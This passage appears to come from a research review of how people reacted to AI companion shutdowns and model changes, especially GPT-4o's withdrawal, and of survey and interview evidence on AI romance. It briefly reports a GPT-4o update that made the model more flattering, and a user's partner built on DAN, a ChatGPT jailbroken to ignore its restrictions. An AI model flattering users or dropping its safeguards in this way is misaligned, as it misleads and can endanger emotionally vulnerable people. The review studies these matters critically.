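The evidence for this argument is thin. Rights language was especially common in posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", appearing in 52% of them, but there were only 31 such posts. In the 41 posts that described the loss of choice explicitly but less harshly, it was no more common than in the rest. The two measures also overlap in meaning, since someone who complains about losing a choice is already close to demanding the right to choose. The posts do show that many protesters objected to how OpenAI made the decision as well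 as to what they had lost.

Wu followed the same hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify. About 40% of these gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, with up to two reasons counted per post.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
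|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public value and ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

Wu also found that in 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. In 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in only 1% did they ask for compensation or a similar remedy. Refunds had been a common subject after Replika's 2023 update, perhaps because many Replika users had paid for a particular feature, whereas ChatGPT subscribers still had a working assistant.

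Wu's percentages are provisional. The labels for reasons have been checked against a human reader on 200 posts, with kappas between 0.50 and 0.80, but the labels for demands and general subjects have not yet been checked. The average account wrote almost ten posts, so the data describe a committed campaign better than they describe GPT-4o's users.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts, most of them from X, from the first 48 hours after the model's withdrawal. Attachment was the main subject of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. English speakers more often joked, insulted OpenAI or criticised its policies. Naito attributes the gap to culture, arguing that people in Japan define themselves more through their relationships.

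A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but the coding rules probably widened it. Naito put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, and posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese. Naito also reports a kappa of 0.82 between the human coder and GPT-5, but they agreed on 123 of the 150 posts, which is 82% raw agreement. The kappa must be lower than that, probably nearer 0.70 judging by how often each category appears. The study didn't test the cultural explanation, and Japanese speakers who post about AI on X may differ from English speakers there in many other ways.

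| Study | Posts | Period | Share expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 150 | August 8–9, 2025 | 78% Japanese, 38% English |
| Lai | 1,482 | August 6–14, 2025 | 27% |
| Wu | 57,419 | August 2025 to March 2026 | 15% |

The three studies measured different things, so the falling percentages don't show that attachment faded. Naito assigned each post one main subject, Lai looked for any expression of attachment, and Wu counted only posts that cited trust or the relationship as a reason to keep the model.

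### Whether the newer models were colder

Many protesters said the models after GPT-4o had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations of ten turns each. The scripts included a grieving person, a lonely retiree and someone trying to start a romance with the chatbot. They ran every script five times with GPT-4o, with o4-mini and with GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of the GPT-5 generation. A language model then scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

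| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Chance could easily explain the differences in empathy, but the changes in the other two rows are more reliable. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing danger but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In one script about a distressed 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

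This is useful evidence about safety, but it doesn't show that the protesters were wrong. The people mourning GPT-4o were comparing a new model with months of conversation, which the scripted user didn't have. The test also used GPT-5-mini through the API, while they had mostly used full-sized GPT-5 models in ChatGPT. The GPT-4o in the test may have differed from theirs too, since according to Wu, OpenAI never released a permanent API copy of the later ChatGPT version, and the newest fixed copy dates from November 2024.

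Michael Keeman's company makes the scoring tool, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. Every model averaged near 9, so the tool may also be unable to distinguish a competent, sympathetic reply from one that a particular person finds warm. In its notice, OpenAI acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", and said that their feedback had shaped the personality of later models. The protesters may have noticed a real change in style and described it as a loss of empathy.

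Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that users remembered its occasional brilliant replies. Their data support this only weakly. GPT-4o's empathy scores did vary more than GPT-5-mini's, but o4-mini's varied even more, and users mounted no comparable campaign for it. Keeman and Keeman say this is because few people used o4-mini for ordinary conversation, which is plausible but untested.

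### Thirty disruptions on 19 platforms

Replika and GPT-4o are the famous cases, and they may have been unusually painful. To compare more cases, Do and colleagues searched for disruptions at 79 apps with at least a million downloads each, and separately for companion services that had shut down. They found 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, and sorted them by what had changed.

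| Type of disruption | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a service, character or model | 11 | Soulmate, a companion app, closes |
| Less interaction, or less of it kept | 7 | Chai shows only the last 14 days of chat |
| Narrower limits on what users and AI may say | 5 | Character.AI restricts romance for teenagers |
| New model behind the same companion | 4 | Character.AI introduces PipSqueak 2 |
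| Loss of one way to reach the companion | 2 | SpicyChat leaves the iPhone |
| Removal of a feature | 1 | Replika stops erotic role-play |

Safety or regulation was the reason for 15 of the events, money or company strategy for 11, and ordinary product development for five. One event had two reasons. The safety and regulation group includes copyright claims and app-store rules as well as efforts to protect children.

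The researchers then rated each event high or low on four kinds of risk:

- relational discontinuity: the change removed or heavily restricted something users needed to continue the relationship (22 events)
- population vulnerability: it directly affected children, people with health problems or a similar group (9 events)
- communication deficit: the company didn't adequately explain the change in advance (20 events)
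- transition-support deficit: the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations (22 events)

The first rating depends on what users could still do, not on how upset they were. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering, which OpenAI rolled back within days, is rated low because users kept the same model. The removal of GPT-4o that August is rated high.

However, users' anger did affect which events made the list. Do and colleagues included a change only if they found a documented negative reaction to it, unless it had completely cut off access to a companion. Only 11 of the 30 events were withdrawals, so this condition applied to most of the list. An update that changed thousands of companions without upsetting anyone would not appear, so the list can't show how often changes cause distress.

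### Estimating the effect of a disruption

For 19 of the events, the researchers had a clear date and enough Reddit activity to measure what happened next. They used an interrupted time series, the method that *Large Language Lovers* applied to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. In simplified form:

expected value on day t = a + b × t + D × (jump + new slope × days since the event)

Here a is the starting level and b is the existing daily trend. D is 0 before the event and 1 from the day it happens, so the terms in brackets apply only from that day on. Suppose a steady 4.0% of a forum's posts express anxiety before a disruption. If the share is 4.4% on the day of the disruption and then falls by 0.02 percentage points a day, the jump is 0.4 points and the new slope is −0.02.

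The data covered the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after, a total of about 7.1 million posts and comments in 44 subreddits. To allow for changes across Reddit as a whole, the model also used the same measures from r/movies, r/mentalhealth and r/alexa. It analysed the 19 events together, so that estimates for events with little data could draw on data from the others. The word-based classifiers were the same kind as those in Yuan and colleagues' study of Replika users and had the same weaknesses.

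In the model, four immediate rises followed an event with average risk. The first three are changes in the odds that a post or comment expresses the feeling. The table converts the published coefficients and their intervals into percentages.

| Measure | Immediate change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
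| Grief activation | +0.065 points | −0.038 to +0.164 points |

Grief activation is the average emotional intensity of the grief-related words in a post, and it rose by about a quarter of the measure's usual spread. The intervals for suicidal expression and grief activation include zero, so the data are compatible with no rise in either. Do and colleagues kept these results because they used a different standard, under which at most about 5% of the reported effects should point in the wrong direction. By that standard, a rise is more likely than a fall, but its size is very uncertain.

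The changes are also small in absolute terms. If 1% of posts on a forum expressed suicidal thoughts, an 11.5% rise in the odds would take the share to about 1.11%, or roughly one more post in 900. Moderators of a forum with thousands of posts a day would still have several more to deal with each day. After the initial jump, stress fell by an estimated 0.4% a day relative to its earlier trend. At that rate the jump would disappear in about two weeks, which is when the data end.

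These figures describe whole forums, so newcomers may have changed a forum's average even if no regular member felt worse, as may also have happened with the Replika posts of 2023. The classifier for suicidal expression could also flag replies in which a member urges someone else to seek help. And since the researchers chose most events partly because users had complained, the average across events probably overstates the effect of a typical update.

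### Which disruptions were worse

Losing the means to continue a relationship predicted worse reactions most consistently. Lack of practical support came second. Of the nine differences in immediate reaction that the researchers report, only three have intervals that exclude zero:

| Events with this risk, compared with events without it | Extra rise in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity: suicidal expression | 46% | 10% to 91% |
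| Relational discontinuity: loneliness | 35% | 3% to 77% |
| No transition support: loneliness | 49% | 7% to 108% |

The bias in how the researchers chose events probably makes the first two results look weaker than they are. The milder changes on the list all caused an outcry, while some of the closures may have upset few people, so the real gap between mild and severe disruptions could be larger. But it is hard to separate four risk ratings with only 19 events. Companies that provide an export tool may also differ in other ways, such as having fewer users in romantic relationships.

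The extra loneliness after unsupported changes faded by about 3.8% a day, so the difference would disappear in about ten days. It is unclear whether people had recovered by then or stopped posting.

Poor communication by companies didn't clearly predict a worse immediate reaction. Depression rose slightly faster afterwards where companies had communicated badly, but the interval includes zero. Users' vulnerability wasn't a reliable predictor either. With so few events, neither result shows that warning people or protecting children is unimportant.

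### How users understand an ending

In *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Jaime Banks studied written answers from 58 users of the app Soulmate, collected around the time it closed. Most experienced the closure as an emotional event as well as a technical one, and many described it as a death, literally or metaphorically. According to Lai's summary, users who saw their companion as an idea or a personality that could move often tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who felt it existed only in that app grieved for someone who was gone.

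Lai applies this distinction to GPT-4o. If Rui exists only in GPT-4o, no other service can offer him, and protest is the only response left. This would explain why few of the posts Lai collected mention moving to another service. Similarly, alternatives were the main subject of only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify. But people who moved quickly had little reason to keep using a hashtag about saving GPT-4o. By February 2026 some users were rebuilding the model themselves, so at least a few thought that part of a partner could be moved.

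Rachel Poonsiriwong, Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok and Pat Pataranutaporn looked at endings across several companion communities in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026). According to Do and colleagues, the study found that reactions depended on who or what users held responsible, whether the ending seemed final, how much control users felt they had, and how human they thought the companion was. Companies can influence some of these factors. For example, telling users that a change is permanent can help them start to adjust, when they might otherwise suspect a temporary fault and keep checking for the old partner to return.

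### Managing the end of a model

The easiest thing a company can do for users is to warn them before withdrawing a companion. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Gahui Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they knew in advance that an immersive AI interaction would end. The warning helped the most attached people most. This experiment is better evidence for giving notice than the forum data, though losing a partner of several years may differ from reaching the end of an experiment.

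Advance notice alone doesn't prevent distress. Soulmate's users had about a week's warning, and many still grieved. OpenAI gave no warning before withdrawing GPT-4o in August 2025 and 15 days' warning in 2026, yet Wu found that #keep4o posts peaked around the second withdrawal. The peak doesn't show that the warning made things worse, because the campaign was larger and better organised by then, and this time the decision was final. Fifteen days was still short compared with the 90 days that OpenAI gave users of o3, a model better known for reasoning than for warmth, in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

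The company behind the chatbot Pi offered practical support by letting users export their conversations. The maker of Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, ran out of money but released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working. Do and colleagues would also count refunds, farewell conversations and links to mental-health services as practical support. They recorded only whether a company had offered any such help, so their results can't show which form works.

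Exporting conversations probably helps some people much more than others. Someone who thinks of their partner as a personality can use the export to rebuild it elsewhere, and someone who is grieving can keep it as a record. It does little for a person who believes that only GPT-4o can be their partner Rui. That person would need legacy access, which means being able to use the old model for a while longer. OpenAI sells this to organisations, which can keep some older models for a limited period while they adapt their work, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Individuals with a partner on an old model have a similar need, although they bring in less revenue.

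Some campaigners want more than a transition period. In October 2026 one of them, known as BlueBeba, proposed that OpenAI publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of retired models, so that people could run GPT-4o themselves. The proposal doesn't cover the training data or methods. According to *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026), companies seldom delete retired models, so the weights would usually still be available to release. But a company can't recall published weights or fix their faults, and anyone could remove whatever safeguards the model has.

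The main argument against keeping old models is that attachment can obstruct changes that make users safer. Naito argues that once people see a model as a companion, they experience even a safety update as the loss of someone close, which makes it harder for a company to act. OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o fits this argument, as do the posts about the switching of sensitive conversations, a safety measure. In Wu's data, 21% of the posts that made a demand opposed this or other changes to how the model behaved. If Keeman and Keeman's scores are right, GPT-4o, which users fought to keep, was also worse at detecting that a teenager was in danger.

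Naito's study counted posts and did not examine any company's decisions, so it can't show how often users' attachment stops a change. In GPT-4o's case, attachment delayed the change by six months. OpenAI's notice of January 2026 gave product improvements and low use as the reasons and did not cite safety. But Wu notes that the company had earlier presented less "emotional reliance" as an advantage of GPT-5, and that a member of its technical staff had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

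Half of the 30 disruptions had no safety reason, so this objection does not justify those companies acting without notice. When a change does protect people, a company can often help them through it without keeping the dangerous feature, for instance by letting them save their conversations. Whether to delay a protective change is a harder question, as it was with Chang and colleagues' proposal to phase in restrictions. Character.AI gave under-18s about a month's notice of its ban on open-ended chat and limited them to two hours a day in the meantime, so for another month they could keep having chats that the company had decided they should not have.

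## What surveys and interviews show about AI romance

Studies of posts miss everyone who has an AI partner but doesn't write about it, so their findings need checking against surveys and interviews. Recent US surveys put the share of adults who have chatted romantically with an AI between about 2% and 19%, largely because they ask different questions. Interviewees mostly confirm what posters write about comfort, dependence and damaging updates. However, they have human partners much more often than the posts suggest, and some of their AI relationships ended quietly. Researchers recruited most of these interviewees from forums and social media, so the interviews are a less independent check on the posts than they seem.

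### How many people have an AI romance

The most quoted figure for adults comes from a 2025 survey of nearly 3,000 US adults by the Wheatley Institute, a family-research centre at Brigham Young University. The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections* reports that 19% of them had "chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner". Among people aged 18 to 30, the rate was 31% for men and 23% for women. Among older adults, it was 15% for men and 10% for women.

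The researchers deliberately included an extra 1,000 young adults, and the 19% appears to describe this youth-heavy sample. People aged 18 to 30 make up about a fifth of US adults, so the rates by age imply a national figure of about 15%. The 19% also includes anyone who had chatted with an AI romantic companion, even for five minutes. Later accounts describe more than chatting. The institute's next report says that one in four people in their 20s had "some regular engagement" with a romantic companion, and a 2026 study of privacy, presumably citing the same survey, says that nearly a third of young men had "dated" an AI partner.

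For *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. They asked whether participants had ever "chatted with a romantic AI companion that acts like a committed romantic partner". Answers ran from 1 (never) to 4 (often), and 15% chose "often". The researchers believe this means at least once a month, but they base that on other surveys. Another 34% had experimented, though the report's summary gives this share as 20% to 30%. Together, these groups make up about half the sample. That is nearly double the rate for all young adults a year earlier, which is surprising in a group that already has partners.

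Willoughby and colleagues also cite a Gallup survey of 2,500 people aged 18 to 28, in which 10% had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. Chen and Hiniker cite a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, in which about one in five high-school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI.

The phrase "or someone they knew" can make the survey result much higher than the share of students who have had an AI romance themselves. Suppose that 1% of students have had one, and that each student would know if any of 20 friends had. The chance that at least one person in a group of 21 has had an AI romance is 1 − 0.99²¹, or 19%. The survey result is therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, but also with much higher rates if students keep these relationships secret.

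The newest and lowest figure comes from Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May 2026 survey of members of the polling firm YouGov's panel. It classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users" because they had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse themselves. Only 9% of this group, or about 2.4% of adult internet users, had used one "for romantic chat".

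| Survey | People asked | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley, 2025 | US adults | Ever chatted with a simulated romantic partner | 19% (about 15% if reweighted) |
| Willoughby and colleagues | Partnered adults aged 18–30 | Chatted "often" with one | 15% |
| Gallup | Adults aged 18–28 | Used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month | 10% |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | High-school students | They or someone they knew had had an AI romance | About 20% |
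| Elon University | US adult internet users | Romantic chat in the past six months | About 2.4% |

The wording explains much of the spread, but probably not all of it. If 15% of everyone aged 18 to 30 often chatted with a romantic companion, they alone would make up about 3% of US adults, which is more than Elon University found for all ages and any frequency. Elon's first question was about language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so it may have screened out some people who use only a companion app. Embarrassment could also lower the figure.

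False yes answers, by contrast, inflate estimates, and they matter most for rare behaviour. If 3% of respondents wrongly say yes, a survey will measure a true rate of 50% as 53%, but a true rate of 3% as 6%, double the real figure. This is a real risk in surveys about AI companions. One team that offered gift certificates to people with AI companions received 502 responses and judged only 43 good enough to analyse. Willoughby and colleagues used attention checks, which catch careless respondents but not those who exaggerate.

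A few per cent of US adults, and a considerably higher share of people in their twenties, probably chat romantically with an AI in a given six-month period. Fewer would call it a relationship, though most of these surveys didn't ask whether they would.

### Why usage logs give lower figures

Chatbot companies can examine how people use their products instead of relying on survey answers. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional, such as requests for counselling or companionship, and that less than 0.1% of all conversations were romantic or sexual role-play. A study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and academic economists, published that September, found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% concerned games and role-play.

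These are shares of conversations or messages, while surveys count people, so the survey figure and the log figure could both be right. Suppose that 1,000 people each have 100 conversations with a chatbot in six months, and 24 of them (2.4%) have four romantic ones each. Then 96 of the 100,000 conversations, or about 0.1%, are romantic.

Analyses of logs can also miss romance that looks like ordinary talk. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told his AI boyfriend each morning that he was having breakfast and getting ready for school, and the companion reminded him to wear sunscreen. He found this romantic, but software might well classify it as small talk or health. Neither company's logs include Replika or Character.AI, where people are more likely to go for a partner. The logs are good evidence that romance is a tiny part of what people do with general-purpose chatbots, but they don't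 measure how many people have an AI partner.

### Where the interviewees came from

Four recent interview studies are relevant to the forum findings. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 interviews and 43 survey responses with 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. It appears to be another version of *Large Language Lovers*, with the same forum, methods and results, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people. The other two studies are Chen and Hiniker's and *The AI Amplifier Effect*, whose participants came from RedNote, a Chinese social platform also known as Xiaohongshu.

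| Study | Interviewees | Where researchers recruited them | Had a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 13 | Reddit, Discord, TikTok | 5 |
| Ma and colleagues | 17 | RedNote (8), Discord (6), Reddit (3) | 5 |
| *The AI Amplifier Effect* | 30 | RedNote | 10 |
| Chen and Hiniker | 16 | Reddit, RedNote, Discord, direct approaches | No total given |

None of these samples can show what people who avoid such communities are like. *The AI Amplifier Effect* required volunteers to have written at least ten posts or comments about their AI partner, which excluded private users. Ma and colleagues encountered a more unusual kind of selection, in which some people asked their AI partners whether to take part, and several then declined.

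Interviews provide information that a single post on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI would rarely include. About half of Lee and colleagues' interviewees described past trauma, and eight of the 13 volunteered that they were autistic or had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Many of them considered this a key reason why an AI companion suited them. But people who find ordinary conversation difficult may also be especially drawn to online forums, so autism and ADHD could be much less common among all people with AI partners.

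The survey responses support one of the clearest findings from posts, that companies strongly influence these relationships. Respondents said the company behind the chatbot influenced their relationship more than their online community or their friends and family did. About a third of the forum's discussion concerned changes to the model or ways to cope with them. But one respondent was glad that a companion running on GPT-5 was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

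### How the relationships begin and end

None of Lee and colleagues' interviewees set out to find an AI partner, which matches the stories on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. But Chen and Hiniker's younger participants often sought company. One was lonely during exams and wanted to talk to a woman. Another turned to Character.AI while her boyfriend was considering leaving her. Several had seen influencers or other users show off their chats on TikTok or YouTube. Ma and colleagues' results fall somewhere in between. Of their 17 participants, 16 began out of curiosity and only one intended to date an AI.

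Much of this difference probably comes from the products studied, since Lee and colleagues focused on general-purpose chatbots, while many of Chen and Hiniker's participants used apps that offer characters or partners.

Interviews also cover endings that few people would post about. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants were no longer in their AI relationships, four of which had lasted one to three months. One man stopped needing his companion when his exams were over. A woman who had started an AI romance after a break-up began seeing more of her friends, and deleted the app about two months later. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, by contrast, about two thirds of the posts with an identifiable stage described relationships of more than six months.

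Other participants found it much harder to leave. Seven had broken up with their companion, and five went back. One woman who had doubted whether her companion's love was real compared life without him to drug withdrawal. Another participant returned to the Kindroid app because "then I do have a boyfriend". Teenagers on r/CharacterAI also describe going back, but these participants said they did so mainly because they were lonely.

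Participants described specific benefits. One woman called her companion a "trial run" and said its encouragement had helped her approach people and make friends when she started college. Another took her psychiatric medication more reliably. But a man whose anxiety had eased stopped his medication and therapy, and counted this as a success. He may have recovered or he may be at risk of relapse, and neither his interview nor a forum post could show which.

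Four of the 16 volunteers had wondered whether, or firmly believed that, their companion shared a reality with them beyond the screen. One man heard a noise while cycling home in tears and stopped to look for his companion, thinking she might have come into the real world to find him. He later saw this as a sign of how fixated he had become. Sixteen volunteers are too few to show how common such beliefs are, but r/MyBoyfriendIsAI bans debate about AI sentience, which probably keeps many of them off the subreddit.

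### AI partners alongside human ones

The MIT researchers concluded from posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI that AI companions mainly serve people without human relationships. But in the three interview studies that counted how many participants also had a human partner, 20 of 60 did. Only about one forum post in twenty mentioned a human partner, but posters had no particular reason to bring it up, whereas interviewers asked.

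Couples differed in how they handled one partner's relationship with an AI. One of Ma and colleagues' participants had bought engraved wedding rings for herself and her AI husband, and took hers off when her human husband was at home. A man spent Valentine's Day stargazing with his AI girlfriend, using a telescope connected to his phone so that it could "see" the sky. His human girlfriend was jealous, and they agreed that he would stop buying gifts for the AI and taking it on dates. In Lee and colleagues' study, one husband asked his wife to end her AI relationship, while another couple included the AI in some of their intimate moments.

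Some people aren't exclusive with one AI either. Ten of Ma and colleagues' 17 participants didn't have a one-to-one relationship with an AI, and nine had several AI partners. A count of posts about "my AI boyfriend" wouldn't show this unless posters mentioned their other AI partners.

The posts probably also understate secrecy. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, about six times as many posts described a human partner who knew about the AI as one who didn't. All but one of Lee and colleagues' interviewees with human partners had told them about the AI. In the survey by Willoughby and colleagues, however, 30% of regular users said their partner knew nothing about their use, and another 25% said their partner knew only part of the truth. Someone hiding an AI partner from a spouse has good reason to avoid both public forums and interviews.

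Willoughby and colleagues link frequent use to less stable relationships and worse communication between partners. Under a heading that says secret soulmates "decrease the stability of real-life relationships", they acknowledge that the direction of causation is unclear. Unhappy partners may turn to AI, as several interviewees did. The two institutes behind the report exist partly to promote marriage and family life, and the researchers call AI love "counterfeit" from the start. This is a reason to rely on the report's data more than its headings, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

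The report is inconsistent about how many regular users found it easier to talk about their feelings with the AI than with real people. The summary gives 68%, while the body gives 88%. Users' views about their partners finding out are also hard to reconcile. Half of regular users expected their partner to react well to learning about the AI, yet 69% of those hiding it thought it important that their partner not find out the full extent.

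Interviews suggest that an AI companion can either help or harm a relationship with a human partner. A woman in *The AI Amplifier Effect* said her relationship with her human partner improved after an AI relieved her stress. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend, and called him "probably the biggest victim". The researchers did not report hearing from either human partner, who might have described the effects differently.

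### RedNote and Chinese-language communities

AI romance became a public topic on RedNote in early 2024, when a user called Lisa documented her relationship with DAN, a version of ChatGPT prompted to ignore its restrictions. Her posts drew more than ten million views. *The AI Amplifier Effect* summarises an earlier study of 1,766 RedNote posts and over 60,000 comments. The study found that posts sharing personal experiences attracted the most engagement, while posts arguing for or against AI romance divided users. Popular posts on RedNote probably over-represent love stories, as they do on Reddit.

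The interviewees for *The AI Amplifier Effect* were mostly women in their late teens and twenties who used ChatGPT or Chinese apps such as Xingye, Doubao and Maoxiang. Like some posters on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, they kept backups, mourned partners after updates, and hid the relationship from family and friends. Otome games, which are romance games made for women, let them describe an AI boyfriend as an extension of a known hobby. English-speaking posters have no equally well-established way of explaining themselves to outsiders.

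At least eight of the 30 said they now had less desire to socialise. Others became more confident, and one woman said she had stopped losing her temper at work. The researchers argue that the effects differ because an AI partner amplifies whatever emotional state the user brings. This fits the case of a woman who became more selfish after starting an AI relationship. Her partner, friends and therapist all noticed the change, which makes her account unusually strong evidence.

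The theory is less convincing for the woman who had become calmer at work. She started using her companion after a violent relationship and at first modelled it on her abusive ex. Amplification would seem to predict more distress, but she gradually reshaped the companion into a guide and recovered. The researchers could reply that the AI amplified her hidden strength. But if they can only infer what someone brought to the AI from how things turned out, no outcome could count against the theory. To test the theory, they would need to measure people's state of mind before the relationship with the AI begins.

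RedNote's users are about 70% female, and women make up an estimated 63% of active members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, according to an automated analysis. These imbalances affect what researchers find in both communities. In the Wheatley surveys, however, men were somewhat more likely than women to have chatted with a romantic AI. Women seem to be more visible in these communities without being the majority of people who chat with romantic AIs.

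### Intimacy with an AI and with a person

Masterson, Ye and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2026) recruited 150 people for *The Imitation of Intimacy* through the research panel Prolific rather than from forums. Fifty were in a relationship with a partner nearby, 50 in a long-distance relationship, and 50 in an intimate relationship with a chatbot. The chatbot group included 30 men and 19 women and had an average age of 39. All three groups answered the same questions about intimacy, such as how much they confided in their partner or chatbot and how well understood they felt.

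On a scale from 1 to 7, average intimacy was 5.70 with chatbots, 6.16 with long-distance partners and 6.18 with partners nearby. In all three groups, people who felt more intimacy were also more satisfied. After the researchers adjusted for intimacy, age and loneliness, satisfaction did not differ reliably by type of partner. They conclude that AI relationships can be as satisfying as human ones.

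Adjusting for closeness weakens that conclusion. The adjusted comparison is between people who feel equally close to their partners, whether chatbot or human, but people with chatbots felt less close on average. If closeness contributes to satisfaction, AI relationships should be somewhat less satisfying overall. A sample of 50 per group could also miss a modest difference. The result still suggests that feeling understood matters in much the same way with a chatbot as with a human partner.

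The researchers defined "intimate" by vulnerability and empathy, so the relationship didn't have to be romantic. One participant described the chatbot as a friend for life, another as a "private support tool". Still, 27 of the 50 people in the chatbot group wanted to extend the relationship into the physical world. These people came from a general research panel, so strong attachment isn't confined to those who join companion forums.

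### Loneliness and well-being

Experiments give the clearest evidence that talking to an AI can relieve loneliness, at least briefly. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, researchers measured how lonely people felt before and after different activities. Talking to an AI companion helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Participants also underestimated how much it would help. Because the researchers assigned the activities, these results support the many posters who say that a companion comforts them.

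It is less certain whether the relief lasts. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes research on severely lonely college students in China. The study measured loneliness after one, three and five months, and students who used Replika became less lonely than those who relied on standard psychological support. A different study, summarised by Metko, found that AI improved mood immediately but that human relationships did more to reduce loneliness over time. These results are compatible, since a chatbot could reduce loneliness more than standard support does but less than human relationships do.

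Surveys of existing users have bleaker findings. In the 2025 Wheatley survey, more than half of men who used AI for romantic or sexual purposes reported high loneliness, almost double the rate for other men. This comparison doesn't show whether the men turned to AI because they were lonely or became lonely because they used it. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues link the lower well-being of sustained users to less interaction with other people. Chatbot use could plausibly cause harm this way, which would fit the accounts of the RedNote interviewees who had lost interest in socialising. But someone whose friends move away might also see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, without the chatbot having caused the isolation or the low mood.

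The experiments and the surveys may both be right if companions ease loneliness temporarily but leave its causes in place. An experiment lasting a few days would detect only the relief. Loneliness scores did not change among the Replika users Yuan and colleagues studied, which would fit this explanation, among others.

People in Elon University's general survey reported much more comfort than harm. After using AI, 77% of the companion users often or sometimes felt better and 16% felt worse, while 7% said the chatbot at times made them feel lonely. They weren't writing for a forum, so the positive tone of many posts is probably not just a performance for other members. However, only 9% of these users had chatted romantically, and the published results don't separate them from people who wanted advice or entertainment. A romance could be more comforting than casual use and also harder to give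 up.
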